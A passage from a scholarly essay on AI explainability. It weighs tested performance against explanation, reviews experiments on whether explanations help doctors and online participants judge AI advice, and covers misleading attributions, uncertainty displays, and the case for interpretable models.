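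Gallery visitors expect to interpret what they see, and they can walk away if they dislike it. They are rarely looking for facts. In *Learning to See*, the charger is on the table in front of them, so nobody mistakes the waves for an accurate image of it. People use some ordinary products under similar conditions. Someone who applies a filter to a holiday photograph can see the original, and someone looking for story ideas can ignore a bad one. Kwon and colleagues similarly suggest that an AI's unexpected output may be useful in brainstorming, whatever produced it.

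Such uses are common. In a survey by the UK's AI Security Institute, cited in Kommers and Holtzman's *AI as Entertainment* (2026), 33% of 2,028 UK residents had used AI in the past year for companionship, emotional support, social interaction or another non-instrumental purpose. In a spring 2025 survey of 1,060 American teenagers, 73% had used AI companions, and the most common reason, given by 30%, was that they were entertaining. Kommers and Holtzman argue that a model's tendency to make things up can be an asset when nobody needs its output to be true. The prevalence of these uses affects the burden of proof, because a default is easier to defend when the exceptions are a handful of artworks than when they are a large share of everyday use.

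However, entertainment is not always harmless, and the figures combine uses with very different risks. Someone who turns to a chatbot for emotional support may act on what it tells them, and may be unable to treat a strange reply as open to interpretation. A voice assistant's mistakes can be amusing in casual use, but mishearing a request to call an ambulance can be dangerous.

One chatbot can also serve both kinds of use within a few minutes. A parent might ask it for a bedtime story about a dragon and then for the right dose of a child's medicine. Invented details are welcome in the story, but an invented dose could harm the child. Both answers come from the same model and appear in the same window, in the same confident prose. Museum visitors know from the setting that they are looking at art, but a chatbot's designer would have to find another way to mark the difference.

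## Whether a well-tested system needs an explanation

A parent who gets a medicine dose from a chatbot can check it against the leaflet in the box. If the doses match, it hardly matters how the chatbot arrived at its answer. Several philosophers argue that thorough verification can also replace explanation in much harder cases, such as diagnosis. If they are right, explainability is a poor default for any system with a good enough record.

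### The argument from tested performance

Their claims fit together as follows.

1. People mostly want a model explained so that they know whether to rely on it.
2. A good record on suitable tests already tells them that, just as clinical trials justify using a drug whose mechanism nobody knows.
3. An explanation gives them little further reason to rely on the model, since it may be unfaithful, and a plausible explanation does not make the output correct.
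4. Where explainable models are less accurate, insisting on them causes avoidable errors, and some of those errors hurt people.
5. People may therefore use a well-tested model without an explanation, and anyone who still demands one has to name another purpose for it.

The philosopher Alex John London compared machine learning with medical practice in 2019. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (Buijsman, 2026) recounts his argument that doctors have often had no theory of why a treatment works, and that a hospital that puts explainability ahead of accuracy will leave more diseases undiagnosed. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain, and researchers are still unsure how lithium steadies mood. Convincing explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long removed the whole breast and the chest muscles beneath it, on the theory that taking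 more tissue would stop a cancer returning, until trials showed that patients lived just as long after smaller operations.

Krishnan (2020), in *Against Interpretability*, treats interpretability as a means to other ends and looks for other ways to reach them. Buijsman reports her replies to two reasons for wanting explanations. If the aim is to justify relying on a model, she argues that a reliable method is justification enough. If the aim is to prevent discrimination, she argues that auditors can find it by comparing outcomes across groups, and engineers can correct it without interpreting the model. Pedeferri (2021), summarizing her paper, quotes her comparison between a causal account of a network's output and a person who, asked for a reason, describes "how their neurons are firing". Krishnan does not claim to have made a decisive case for abandoning interpretability.

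Explanation methods also explain less than people might expect from the name. Renftle and colleagues list seven questions someone might ask about a spam filter and find that existing methods address only one, how the filter distinguishes spam from other mail.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, base the claim about test records on reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. People trust their eyesight on this basis without knowing any optics. Similarly, a doctor may believe a model's diagnosis if the model gives trustworthy results most of the time. Durán and Jongsma also doubt that explanations could justify belief any better. Suppose a second model draws a heat map over a photograph of a mole to show which parts led the first model to call it cancerous. The doctor can't see how the second model works either, so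 she has no good reason to believe the heat map.

This objection is hard to reconcile with reliabilism. If a good test record can justify trust in an opaque diagnostic model, it should also justify trust in an opaque explaining model. But the explaining model is harder to test. A biopsy shows whether the mole was cancerous, but usually nothing comparable shows whether the heat map picked out the parts of the image that the diagnostic model used.

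### Drugs, new patients and updates

In a clinical trial, researchers randomly choose which patients get a drug and compare their outcomes with those of the other patients. In a typical accuracy test, engineers compare a model's outputs with known answers in stored records. This shows how often the outputs are right, but not whether patients do better when their doctors use them. Buijsman makes this objection to London, Krishnan, and Durán and Jongsma. Doctors may ignore good advice or follow bad advice, and he cites an experiment in which people did no better with an 86%-accurate adviser than without it. Defenders of tested performance can accept this and call for trials that compare doctors working with and without the model. A successful trial would justify using the model without an explanation of how it works.

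Drugs and models are both used on people unlike those in the tests. Drug trials often leave out the very old and people with several illnesses, but doctors still prescribe the drugs to them. However, a drug acts through body chemistry that most people share, while a model may depend on anything that happened to coincide with the right answers in its data. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) mentions models for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that turned out to detect patterns in hospital workflow instead of the disease. Such a model could pass every test in the hospital that supplied its data and fail in a hospital with different routines.

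Updates further weaken the comparison with aspirin. Every aspirin tablet contains the same molecule as the tablets in the trials, but retraining a model produces a new one, which may do better on average and still get some cases wrong that the old version got right. The old version's test results are therefore only indirect evidence about the new one.

An average can also hide poor accuracy in a small group. Suppose a diagnostic model is right in 95.7% of ordinary cases but in only 60% of cases of a rare condition, which 2% of patients have. Out of 10,000 patients, the model gets about 9,379 of the 9,800 ordinary cases and 120 of the 200 rare cases right, so its overall accuracy is 95%. A hospital that looks only at the overall figure will not learn that patients with the rare condition have a 40% chance of a wrong answer. If the hospital then uses the model in a specialist clinic where 30%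 of patients have the condition, accuracy there will be about 85%.

Reporting results for each group would expose the weakness without explaining any output, but only if the test includes enough cases from each group. A test on 500 patients would include about ten with the rare condition, and a model that is right for 60% of such patients would still get at least eight of those ten right in about one test in six. Someone also has to suspect that the group matters. Krishnan's reply about discrimination has the same limit, because an auditor can compare outcomes only across groups that someone has recorded.

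Even an imperfect explanation can help by suggesting what to test. If heat maps keep highlighting a ruler at the edge of the photographs, engineers can collect photographs without rulers and measure the model's accuracy on those. The results would settle whether doctors should rely on the model, which the heat maps alone could not do.

### Testing for the wrong thing

A test compares outputs with a record of right answers, and someone has to decide what goes into that record. A model can score well on a measure that doesn't match what its users need, like the pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low-risk because they had received extra care. The record can also be incomplete. A bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, so it can't check whether its model was right about the people it refused. If the model wrongly refuses everyone with irregular earnings, its measured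 accuracy won't reflect those mistakes.

Accuracy also doesn't show which errors are worse. McDermid and colleagues point out that developers decide this when they train a model. The makers of a self-driving car may accept many false sightings to miss fewer real pedestrians.

Durán (2025) has a partial answer, because he judges reliability by more than test scores. His three types of evidence are technical performance, scientific practice in computing, and what he calls the social construction of reliability. Buijsman illustrates the difference with a system that scores people's criminality from photographs of their faces. It might do well on an accuracy test and still not count as reliable, because experts know that face shape does not indicate criminality.

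This answer brings back some of the explanation that the argument set out to avoid. Experts can reject the face-scoring system only because they know that it uses faces. To make the same check on a model that draws on thousands of inputs, they need to know which inputs matter, and that amounts to a rough global explanation. The philosopher Sullivan similarly holds that opacity is mainly a problem when people lack evidence connecting a model to the thing in the world it represents. To judge that connection, they need to know the general features on which the model relies, but not how it works in detail.

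Durán and Jongsma hold that reliable knowledge is necessary but not sufficient to justify a doctor's actions. A doctor can have a correct prognosis and still not know whether the patient would want the treatment.

### Decisions that need reasons

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, rejects a general requirement of explainability without appealing to test records. He argues that whether a decision needs an explanation depends on its context and the harm it could do, whatever technology produced it. Someone refused a loan should be given reasons whether a clerk, a points table or a neural network made the decision. Requiring explainability of all AI would put harmless uses, such as an app that sorts holiday photographs, at risk for no benefit.

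On this view, a designer should start from how an output affects people, and the use of a neural network doesn't by itself determine whether a system needs an explanation. Members of the public seem to make similar distinctions. *A cold, technical decision-maker* (Woodruff, Asare Anderson and colleagues, 2020) cites British research with citizens' juries, groups of ordinary people who spend several days hearing expert evidence. The jurors put accuracy ahead of explainability in healthcare, but not in the non-medical situations they considered. Their preferences can't establish what anyone is owed, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that a system needs an explanation simply because it uses AI.

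Robbins also argues that requiring explainability would make the AI redundant. In his view, an explanation is useful only to people who already know which considerations are acceptable for the decision, and those people could write the considerations into ordinary software instead of using machine learning.

Knowing which considerations are acceptable is not always enough to write the software. A dermatologist can see that a ruler in the photograph is a bad reason to diagnose cancer without being able to write rules that recognise a melanoma. A loan officer knows that a decision may depend on income but not on religion, without knowing exactly how much weight to give income. Machine learning and explanations are both useful when people can recognise a bad reason but cannot yet list all the good ones, which is often the case.

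### Whether machines face a double standard

People are often poor at explaining their own decisions. Afroogh and colleagues give the example of someone who says they chose a seat for its comfort or lighting, when the real cause was which hand they favour. John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that calls for explainable AI may hold it to a higher standard than people. A loan officer can say that an applicant's income was too low for the repayments, and nobody asks what happened in the officer's brain. Zerilli and colleagues conclude that explanations of algorithms should also be in terms of reasons and goals, and need not describe their internal workings.

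Their argument weakens the demand for explanation but doesn't remove it, since equal treatment would still require the bank to give reasons. It is also unclear whether current methods can provide the right kind of reason. Savulescu, Babic and Cohen distinguish a motivating reason, which moved someone to act, from a normative reason, which would justify the act. They think a good explanation should give the motivating reason, and that post-hoc methods are meant to do this but provide a normative reason at most. Low income might justify refusing a loan even if it played no part in the model's calculation.

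Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied in 2022 that a double standard is sometimes justified, and applied their argument to automated transport. Driving does give reasons to treat people and machines differently. Other road users know roughly what mistakes human drivers make, such as misjudging a gap when tired. Buijsman mentions Tesla software that classified the full moon as an orange traffic light, which made cars slow down in the middle of the highway. Few testers would have thought to check for that. A software fault is also shared by every car that runs the software, while a driver's bad habit affects only one car. Engineers who understand the fault can correct it in all the cars at once, so an explanation of how the software works is of practical use to them.

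These grounds justify asking more of software for the people who must find and fix its faults, but they don't show that a patient needs to hear more about a model's reasoning than about a doctor's.

### Certification in place of explanation

Afroogh and colleagues propose that experts in each field test an opaque model's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes, and certify its performance. The proposal includes standard tests for each field, expert review panels and audit trails that record how accurate the predictions were in different settings. Users would then rely on the model because they trust the experts. Patients similarly trust doctors partly because professional bodies have examined and licensed them, and take prescribed drugs without understanding pharmacology.

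The paper's argument is narrower than its title suggests. Afroogh and colleagues object to post-hoc explanations of complex models, mainly neural networks and language models, when the purpose is to shape users' trust. They do not object to models that people can read directly, and they want developers to keep studying opaque models for debugging and safety. They accept that a system that was right in every case would need no explanation in practice, so the dispute concerns systems that make mistakes.

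They cite experiments in which explanations made people worse at noticing a system's errors. They also argue that if an explaining model matches the original completely, people can understand the original and never needed the second model. If it matches only partly, someone needs a third model to explain how the first two are related, then a fourth, and so on without end.

An approximate explanation of a model doesn't need a further explanation to be useful. A road map leaves out most of the landscape, but a driver can use it without a second map if they have a fair idea of how accurate it is and what it is good for. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, an article in the *Hastings Center Report*, argues that in medicine, approximations can help users understand how a system behaves, make clinicians and AI more accurate as a team, and help clinicians justify their decisions.

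Afroogh and colleagues also reject a compromise in which experts check the explanations. They argue that an expert's approval of an unfaithful explanation only turns it into "expert-endorsed misinformation". They cite Kuro, a system that was 90% accurate but achieved only 10% user engagement, as evidence that technical improvements can't make explainable AI succeed when designers neglect social factors. The example is at least as much of a problem for certification, because engagement was low despite Kuro's accuracy.

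In practice, experts also can't check every kind of output. A pathologist can check a model's reading of a tissue sample by looking at the sample, but a loan officer can't check a repayment forecast this way. For such predictions, experts can certify only the model's record on past cases, which has few cases from rare groups, includes results from outdated versions, and lacks data on refused applicants. Afroogh and colleagues acknowledge further risks, including biased experts, delays, and powerful interests that might capture the process through professional gatekeeping.

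### Proofs that a computer has checked

Mathematics is a cleaner test of what explanation adds, because a computer can sometimes determine whether an output is correct. According to the four colour theorem, four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two regions sharing a border have the same colour. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 by reducing it to nearly 2,000 cases, too many to check by hand, and having a computer work through them. Some mathematicians worried that the program, or the long argument around it, might contain a mistake.

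In 2005 Georges Gonthier removed most of that doubt with Coq, a proof checker. The user writes the theorem and every step of its proof in a formal language, and the program checks that each step follows from the earlier ones by fixed rules. The check requires no insight into why the proof works, so a mathematician who can't follow the argument can still be confident that the theorem is true, provided the formal statement matches the theorem she has in mind.

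Someone has to understand the theorem's statement, since Coq would accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem, such as one that misdefines neighbouring regions. This is again the problem of the wrong target, but it is much easier to handle here because the definitions are usually far shorter than the proof and a specialist can read them separately. A bank has no comparably short and exact statement of what a good lending decision is.

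The geometer William Thurston argued in 1994 that the controversy over Appel and Haken's proof had little to do with doubts about its correctness. He thought people wanted to understand the proof as well as to know that the theorem was true.

An explanation adds almost nothing to the certainty of a checked theorem, but someone who knows why the proof works may be able to apply the idea to a related problem, or notice that the proof doesn't need one of its assumptions. Checking the proof in Lean doesn't help with either. An explanation also helps listeners judge whether the author understands the work and could answer questions about it. These benefits concern what people can do with a result after they have accepted it. The argument from tested performance leaves them out because it treats explanation mainly as a way to decide what to rely on.

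A mathematician who uses AI to find a proof can offer this kind of understanding by showing why each step is needed, even if she doesn't know why the model tried that approach. Buijsman would similarly allow opaque AI to support high-stakes decisions, as long as a person can explain the final decision without referring to the system's inner workings. A loan officer might use an opaque model to find applications with inconsistent figures, then examine the figures herself and decide on grounds she can state. The arrangement fails if she adopts the model's recommendation and thinks of reasons afterwards, because the applicant then gets an unfaithful explanation from a person instead of from software.

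## Whether explanations help people judge a system's advice

Supporters of explainability expect explanations to help people, such as a loan officer using an opaque model, accept the model's advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Researchers have tested this claim on doctors, nurses and thousands of paid online workers. Explanations often made people more likely to follow the advice whether or not it was right, but they helped people judge the advice in some tasks where they made it easier to check.

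### Agreement and correct decisions

Suppose a system gives right advice in 80 of 100 cases. Its users either accept the advice or work the case out themselves. When they work it out themselves, they are right 60% of the time, sometimes because they reach the system's answer on their own. Without explanations, they accept 85% of the right advice and 50% of the wrong advice. A persuasive explanation raises those figures to 95% and 70%. The last column shows an explanation whose only effect is to help people spot errors.

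| | No explanation | Persuasive explanation | Error-revealing explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 68 of 80 | 76 of 80 | 68 of 80 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 10 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| All advice accepted | 78 | 90 | 74 |
| Correct decisions | 81.2 | 82 | 83.6 |

With the persuasive explanation, users agree with the system in 12 more cases but make less than one additional correct decision, and they accept four more pieces of wrong advice. If those four are missed cancers, the hospital is worse off even though its overall accuracy has risen slightly. The error-revealing explanation produces the best decisions but the least agreement, so a designer who asked users how much they trusted the system might well choose the wrong explanation.

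Accuracy can also improve without anyone judging the advice better. If a system is much more accurate than its users, anything that makes them agree with it more often will raise their accuracy. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) found this pattern in the earlier studies it reviewed. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time on their own and 74.6% with a system's help, while the system alone was right 87.0% of the time. Explanations had brought people closer to the system's accuracy, but people would have matched it by copying every answer.

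### Experiments up to 2023

Bansal and colleagues therefore ran experiments in which people and the system were about equally good. In these experiments, 1,626 online workers judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a US law-school entrance test. The system judged 84% of the reviews correctly, compared with 85% to 87% for people in pilot studies. It answered 65% of the logic questions correctly, compared with 67% for people. Some participants saw only the system's recommendation and confidence level. Others also saw an explanation, such as the words in a review that had most influenced the recommendation.

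On the beer reviews, participants who saw the recommendation and the confidence figure got 89% right, which was better than either people or the system alone. Those who also saw an explanation got 88% right. Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on any of the three tasks, even when a human expert wrote them. They tended to help when the system was right. When it was wrong, they made people less accurate on the beer reviews and the logic questions, but about 5% more accurate on the book reviews. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the system's mistakes about books were obvious to people, who then learned to rely on it less. Because everyone who got advice also saw a confidence figure, the experiment didn't test whether explanations would improve on a recommendation alone.

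Clinicians did little better at rejecting bad advice. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes an experiment that Jabbour, Sjoding, Wiens and colleagues published in 2023. They asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused real patients' acute respiratory failure. The case descriptions included chest X-rays. The clinicians saw some cases without AI advice, some with advice from a standard model and some with advice from a deliberately biased one. About half also got heat maps showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model.

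Without AI, the clinicians were 73.0% accurate. The standard model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and 4.4 points with them. The biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without heat maps and 9.1 points with them. The heat maps recovered about two of the eleven points lost, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The margin of error ran from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2, so the heat maps may have helped moderately, but even a 7.2-point gain would not have made up for the 11.3-point loss.

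Smaller medical studies have found similar results. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. An AI prediction raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a map of the pixels that influenced the prediction raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain. The reviewers judged only eight of the studies they covered (15.7%), including this one, to have a low risk of bias.

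In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, 86 intensive-care doctors chose doses of two drugs for patients on a computer. AI suggestions strongly influenced the doses, but suggestions with a simple explanation were no more influential than those without one. The doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were did not correlate with how much the explanations changed their prescriptions. This is a reason to be careful with surveys in which users say they want or value explanations.

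*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports that explained advice improved participants' accuracy, but notes that the study included only cases in which the advice was correct. Participants could improve just by agreeing more often, so the result doesn't show whether explanations help people reject bad advice.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They measured differences in standard deviations to compare tasks with different scoring. People with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the two working alone. Neither explaining the AI's advice nor showing its confidence made a significant difference. They suggested that researchers put less effort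 into both and more into how people and machines divide the work.

The result did depend on whether the person or the AI was better at the task. In a set of experiments that all used the same design, an AI with 73% accuracy helped people identify birds. The people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, so working together avoided some of the mistakes that each made alone. When an AI of the same accuracy helped people identify fake hotel reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with it, which was worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the machine. Explanations may therefore be least useful to the people who seem to need them most, because those people know too little about the task to recognise a bad explanation.

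### Evidence from language models

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a later study by the same team, used AI agents to find and read experiments on generative AI and extract the results, with the researchers checking samples. By October 2026 it had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier review. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.35. Unlike in the earlier review, explanations were associated with a larger improvement over people working alone (p = 0.002).

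That finding is weaker evidence for explanations than it seems. Vaccaro and colleagues treat it as exploratory because they tested many factors without correcting for the number of tests, and because the experiments with explanations may have differed from the rest in other ways. People with an accurate assistant can also do better than they would alone just by agreeing with it more, without judging its advice any better.

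When language models answer a factual question, they usually add an explanation without being asked. The explanation gives reasons to believe the answer, but need not describe how the model arrived at it. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested the effect of such explanations on 308 American adults. Each participant answered eight difficult two-choice questions with the help of a fictitious assistant called Theta, which answered half of them incorrectly. The researchers varied whether Theta's answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

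The first two columns of figures below come from the experiment. The others are calculated from them, and the last is based on the assumption that people would accept right and wrong answers at the same rates as in the experiment if Theta were right 80% of the time.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Participants' accuracy, Theta right 50% of the time | Participants' accuracy, Theta right 80% of the time |
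|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 58.1% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 66.0% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 65.1% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 68.5% |

When people saw only Theta's answer, they accepted more wrong answers than right ones. Kim and colleagues had chosen the questions because most people in a pilot study got them wrong, so Theta's wrong answers tended to look plausible. Explanations made people accept more answers of both kinds, whereas sources made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, which is the effect explanations should have if they help people judge advice.

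With a more accurate assistant, though, explanations would improve people's scores about as much as sources would. Readers who believed Theta every time would score even higher, at 80%. This may be partly why explanations look helpful in studies that compare people using AI with people working alone. As AI becomes more accurate, persuading people to agree with it will raise their scores further, while the remaining errors become harder to notice.

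Explanations also made people less inclined to investigate. When Theta was wrong, participants said they would ask a follow-up question 65% of the time if it gave only its answer, but 28% of the time if it included an explanation. With an explanation, they were also more confident in their final answers and rated Theta's justification more highly, even when both were wrong.

### When an explanation makes checking easier

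Three of Theta's twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, along with populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which make Brazil's share roughly half. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. Kim and colleagues did not plant the contradictions, which occurred in only three questions, so other differences between the questions may account for some of the gap. Still, readers could use the contradictions to catch the error without already knowing the answer.

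Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking advice against the effort of accepting it. An explanation reduces over-reliance only if it makes checking much easier, and in many earlier experiments the explanations didn't. For example, to check an estimate of a meal's calories, a person has to estimate the calories in each ingredient, which is about as hard as estimating the total without help.

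Five studies tested this idea with 731 participants, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. The mazes were grids of 10, 25 or 50 squares a side. A simulated AI recommended an exit and was right 80% of the time. In some conditions it also highlighted the route to that exit. When its answer was wrong, the route passed through a wall, so anyone who traced it could see the mistake.

In the small and medium mazes, highlighting the route did not change how often people accepted wrong answers. In the large mazes, it made them accept fewer wrong answers and choose the correct exit more often. Tracing a highlighted line is much quicker than solving a large maze alone. The benefit was smaller when the AI gave its route in words ("left, up, right, up"), which participants had to match to the maze step by step. Paying people more for correct answers also reduced over-reliance. The results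 contradict the idea that over-reliance is an unavoidable human bias and show that explanations can reduce it, as their supporters hope.

Unlike most explanations, the maze explanations were always accurate, and every wrong answer came with a visible error. A heat map over an X-ray has no equivalent of a maze wall to make a mistake visible. It may show that the lower left lung influenced the model's output, but the doctor still has to decide whether there is pneumonia there.

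Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, who had both worked on the experiments with Bansal, generalized this in 2023. They argued that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer, and that most do not, because they describe how a model reached its answer. Knowing which words led a model to call a review positive does not show that the review is positive. Their account fits the maze results and the effect of Theta's sources, which readers could open and compare with the answer.

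It also makes explanation harder to distinguish from verification. Participants could check a highlighted route without knowing anything about the AI, just as they could if another person had drawn it. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that the route counts as an explanation because the choice of exit follows from the steps that lead to it. Even so, the maze studies are better evidence for giving users something they can check than for telling them how a model works.

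A loan officer would get limited help of this kind. If an explanation gives a very low income as the main reason for a refusal, she might check the applicant's payslip and find that the bank recorded £3,000 instead of £30,000. An explanation can help her correct the data even if she can't check the forecast.

Checking an answer is often harder than it looks, even for experts. In *Explainable AI Reloaded* (2024), Ehsan and Riedl describe asking ChatGPT to summarise a paper they had written. It invented the authors' names, which they noticed at once. It also said the paper's framework had three dimensions instead of two, which Ehsan almost missed. Ehsan and Riedl suggest breaking a question into smaller ones whose answers a user can check more easily. They also recommend showing users what colleagues did with similar advice. Even without an explanation of the model, a salesperson who learns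 that most of the team rejected an AI's suggested price has a reason to look again, although the team can be wrong too.

Another approach is to make people think before they see the advice. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested "cognitive forcing functions", such as making people wait for the AI's answer or make their own decision first. Vasconcelos and colleagues report that these reduced over-reliance more than simply showing explanations did, but also made people reject more of the AI's correct advice. Participants did best with the versions they liked and trusted least. A company that chooses the design its customers say they prefer may therefore choose one that makes them less accurate.

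### Explanations that mislead

An explanation can mislead even people who study it carefully. A post-hoc explanation may be unfaithful to the model, or, as Afroogh and colleagues point out, its faithfulness may be unknown. A user who sees only the explanation can't tell how accurately it describes the model.

Even a correctly calculated explanation may not answer the user's question. Suppose a credit model that uses only income gives applicants an 80% chance of repaying on average, and gives an applicant who earns £30,000 a 69% chance. SHAP attributes the 11-point gap to income, the only input. The applicant may want to know whether earning another £1,000 would help. It would if the model's estimate rises steadily with income, but not if the estimate dips between £30,000 and £31,000 before rising again. Models of both kinds can give the same average and the same 69%, in which case SHAP gives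 the same explanation for both.

Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved in 2024 that this problem extends to complex models. Their impossibility theorems cover methods, such as SHAP, that assign each input a share of the output and are both complete and linear. A method is complete if the shares add up to the difference between the output and a baseline, such as the average. It is linear if, when a model adds together the outputs of two smaller models, each input's share is the sum of its shares in those two. Some models, such as neural networks, are flexible enough to behave in very different ways near a given case. Anyone who uses such a method to infer how one of these models behaves near that case can do no better than random guessing. This applies to inferring whether raising an input would raise the output, or what an applicant could change to get a different decision.

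The theorems apply when someone has only the attributions and cannot assume that the model is as simple as a points table. In a table where every extra £1,000 of income adds the same number of points, SHAP's figures do reflect what a rise in income would do. The theorems also don't cover every possible explanation. If an applicant asks what another £1,000 would do, the bank can run the model again with the higher income. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this kind of direct test once it is clear what someone wants to know.

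People can also misread an accurate explanation. In *Explainability pitfalls*, Ehsan and Riedl (2024) use the title term for harmful effects of explanations that nobody intended or foresaw, unlike dark patterns, which designers create to deceive users. Their example comes from an earlier experiment in which people watched videos of three robots crossing a field of rolling boulders and lava to fetch supplies. The robots moved identically, but one gave reasons for its actions in plain language, one only announced what it was doing, and one displayed unlabelled numbers.

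The numbers were Q-values, the robot's estimates of how good each action was. They showed which action the robot rated highest but not why. The researchers had included them only as a baseline and didn't tell participants what they were. Yet people with and without a background in AI both took them as a sign of intelligence. Those with a background in AI associated mathematics with logical thought, and some expected to be able to use the numbers later even though they couldn't interpret them. Those without one thought the robot must be clever because they couldn't understand its output.

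The participants watched videos and gave opinions but had no advice to accept or reject, so the study can't show that the numbers would cause bad decisions. The finding counts against the conjecture from AI art that mystery makes people more critical, because here incomprehensible output made both groups more impressed. Ehsan and Riedl recommend explanations that invite reflection, such as showing how different inputs would change the output. They also want designers to test explanations on the people who will use them, since none of the researchers had expected this reaction to the numbers.

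### Showing uncertainty

If people mainly need to know when advice might be wrong, a system could show them how uncertain it is. Zhang and Hußmann, in *How to Manage Output Uncertainty*, argue that users' real problem is doubt about whether a particular output is correct, and that opacity only contributes to it. Most drivers don't understand their car's brakes but don't want an explanation, because the brakes work every time. A program that sorts email by a few simple rules can be completely transparent, but users may still check every folder because the rules will misplace some messages.

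They cite the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, among others, as evidence that showing a model's confidence helps people trust it appropriately. Those experiments can't establish this, because they had no group that saw recommendations without confidence figures. The 2024 meta-analysis also found no significant benefit from showing confidence. A confidence figure is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that the system is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. Neural networks are often badly calibrated, and Bansal and colleagues had to adjust their model's figures before showing them to participants. Even with a calibrated figure of 80%, a user can't know whether a particular recommendation is among the 20% that are wrong.

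Users may also misunderstand the display. Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, tested a planning tool on 16 staff at a German hospital, 12 of whom were ward managers or their assistants. The tool forecast how much care patients would need and how many staff would be absent over the next 30 days. One version showed each forecast as a line. Another added a shaded band for the range of likely values and a note that a wider band meant a less certain forecast.

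Participants could usually tell from the forecasts which days needed more or fewer staff, but they often failed to identify the days with the most or least uncertainty. Many looked at the band's highest or lowest point instead of its width, even after reading the note. Their average confidence in their decisions, on a seven-point scale, was 5.00 with the line alone and 3.94 with the band. It was 4.44 with a third version that also showed how accurate the previous month's forecasts had been, which was not significantly different from either of the others.

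Lower confidence can be a good result if a planner was too sure of a forecast. In this study, however, confidence had no significant relation to how well people answered questions about the forecasts, and many had misread the band that lowered their confidence. The drop therefore probably reflects confusion at least as much as a better understanding of the risks. A study of sixteen people at one hospital can't settle the matter, and other formats may work better. Rollwagen and colleagues cite research on skin-cancer screening in which people adjusted their reliance more appropriately when the system gave its uncertainty as a frequency, such as being wrong in three out of ten similar cases.

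The same staff also judged six suggested changes to a rota, with and without a short reason for each, such as "reduction of overstaffing". They accepted an average of 4.50 suggestions with reasons and 4.44 without, and their confidence hardly changed either. Most of those who engaged with the reasons found them useful. Eye-tracking glasses showed that the reasons drew attention away from the rota, whose typical share of viewing time fell from 71% to 64%. Rollwagen and colleagues infer that people used the reasons as reassurance instead of checking the rota. That is plausible, but the researchers counted how many suggestions people accepted, not how many of those were bad, so the study doesn't show whether the reasons led staff to make worse decisions.

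Several planners asked what they were supposed to do with information about uncertainty. Zhang and Hußmann propose giving people control over the output, so they can correct a partly wrong answer instead of accepting or rejecting it whole. They describe a tool that finds medical images similar to a patient's scan. Doctors can mark the region that matters and adjust how much weight the search gives to different clinical features. One planner in the hospital study suggested the simpler approach of putting extra nurses on the rota for days when the forecast of absences was especially uncertain.

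## What is lost when only interpretable models are allowed

Since explanations of an opaque model can mislead people, a bank might prefer to use only models that its staff can read, such as a points table or a small decision tree. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued for this in 2019. *It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) describes her position as a call for researchers to abandon black-box models for high-stakes decisions and use interpretable ones instead. But simpler models may make more mistakes, and an applicant who is wrongly refused gains little from seeing exactly how it happened. How much accuracy the bank would lose depends mostly on the kind of data it has.

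### Why the loss can be zero

Let F be all the models a bank could use, and G the interpretable ones among them. Every model in G is also in F, so searching only G can't turn up anything better than the best model in F:

lowest error in G ≥ lowest error in F

Allowing only interpretable models loses no performance whenever one of the best models is interpretable. If people's chances of repaying a loan came from adding up separate contributions from income, debt and missed payments, a points table could predict repayment as well as any neural network.

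In practice the bank gets the best model in neither class, because it has to choose one using a limited number of past loans. Its actual error has two parts:

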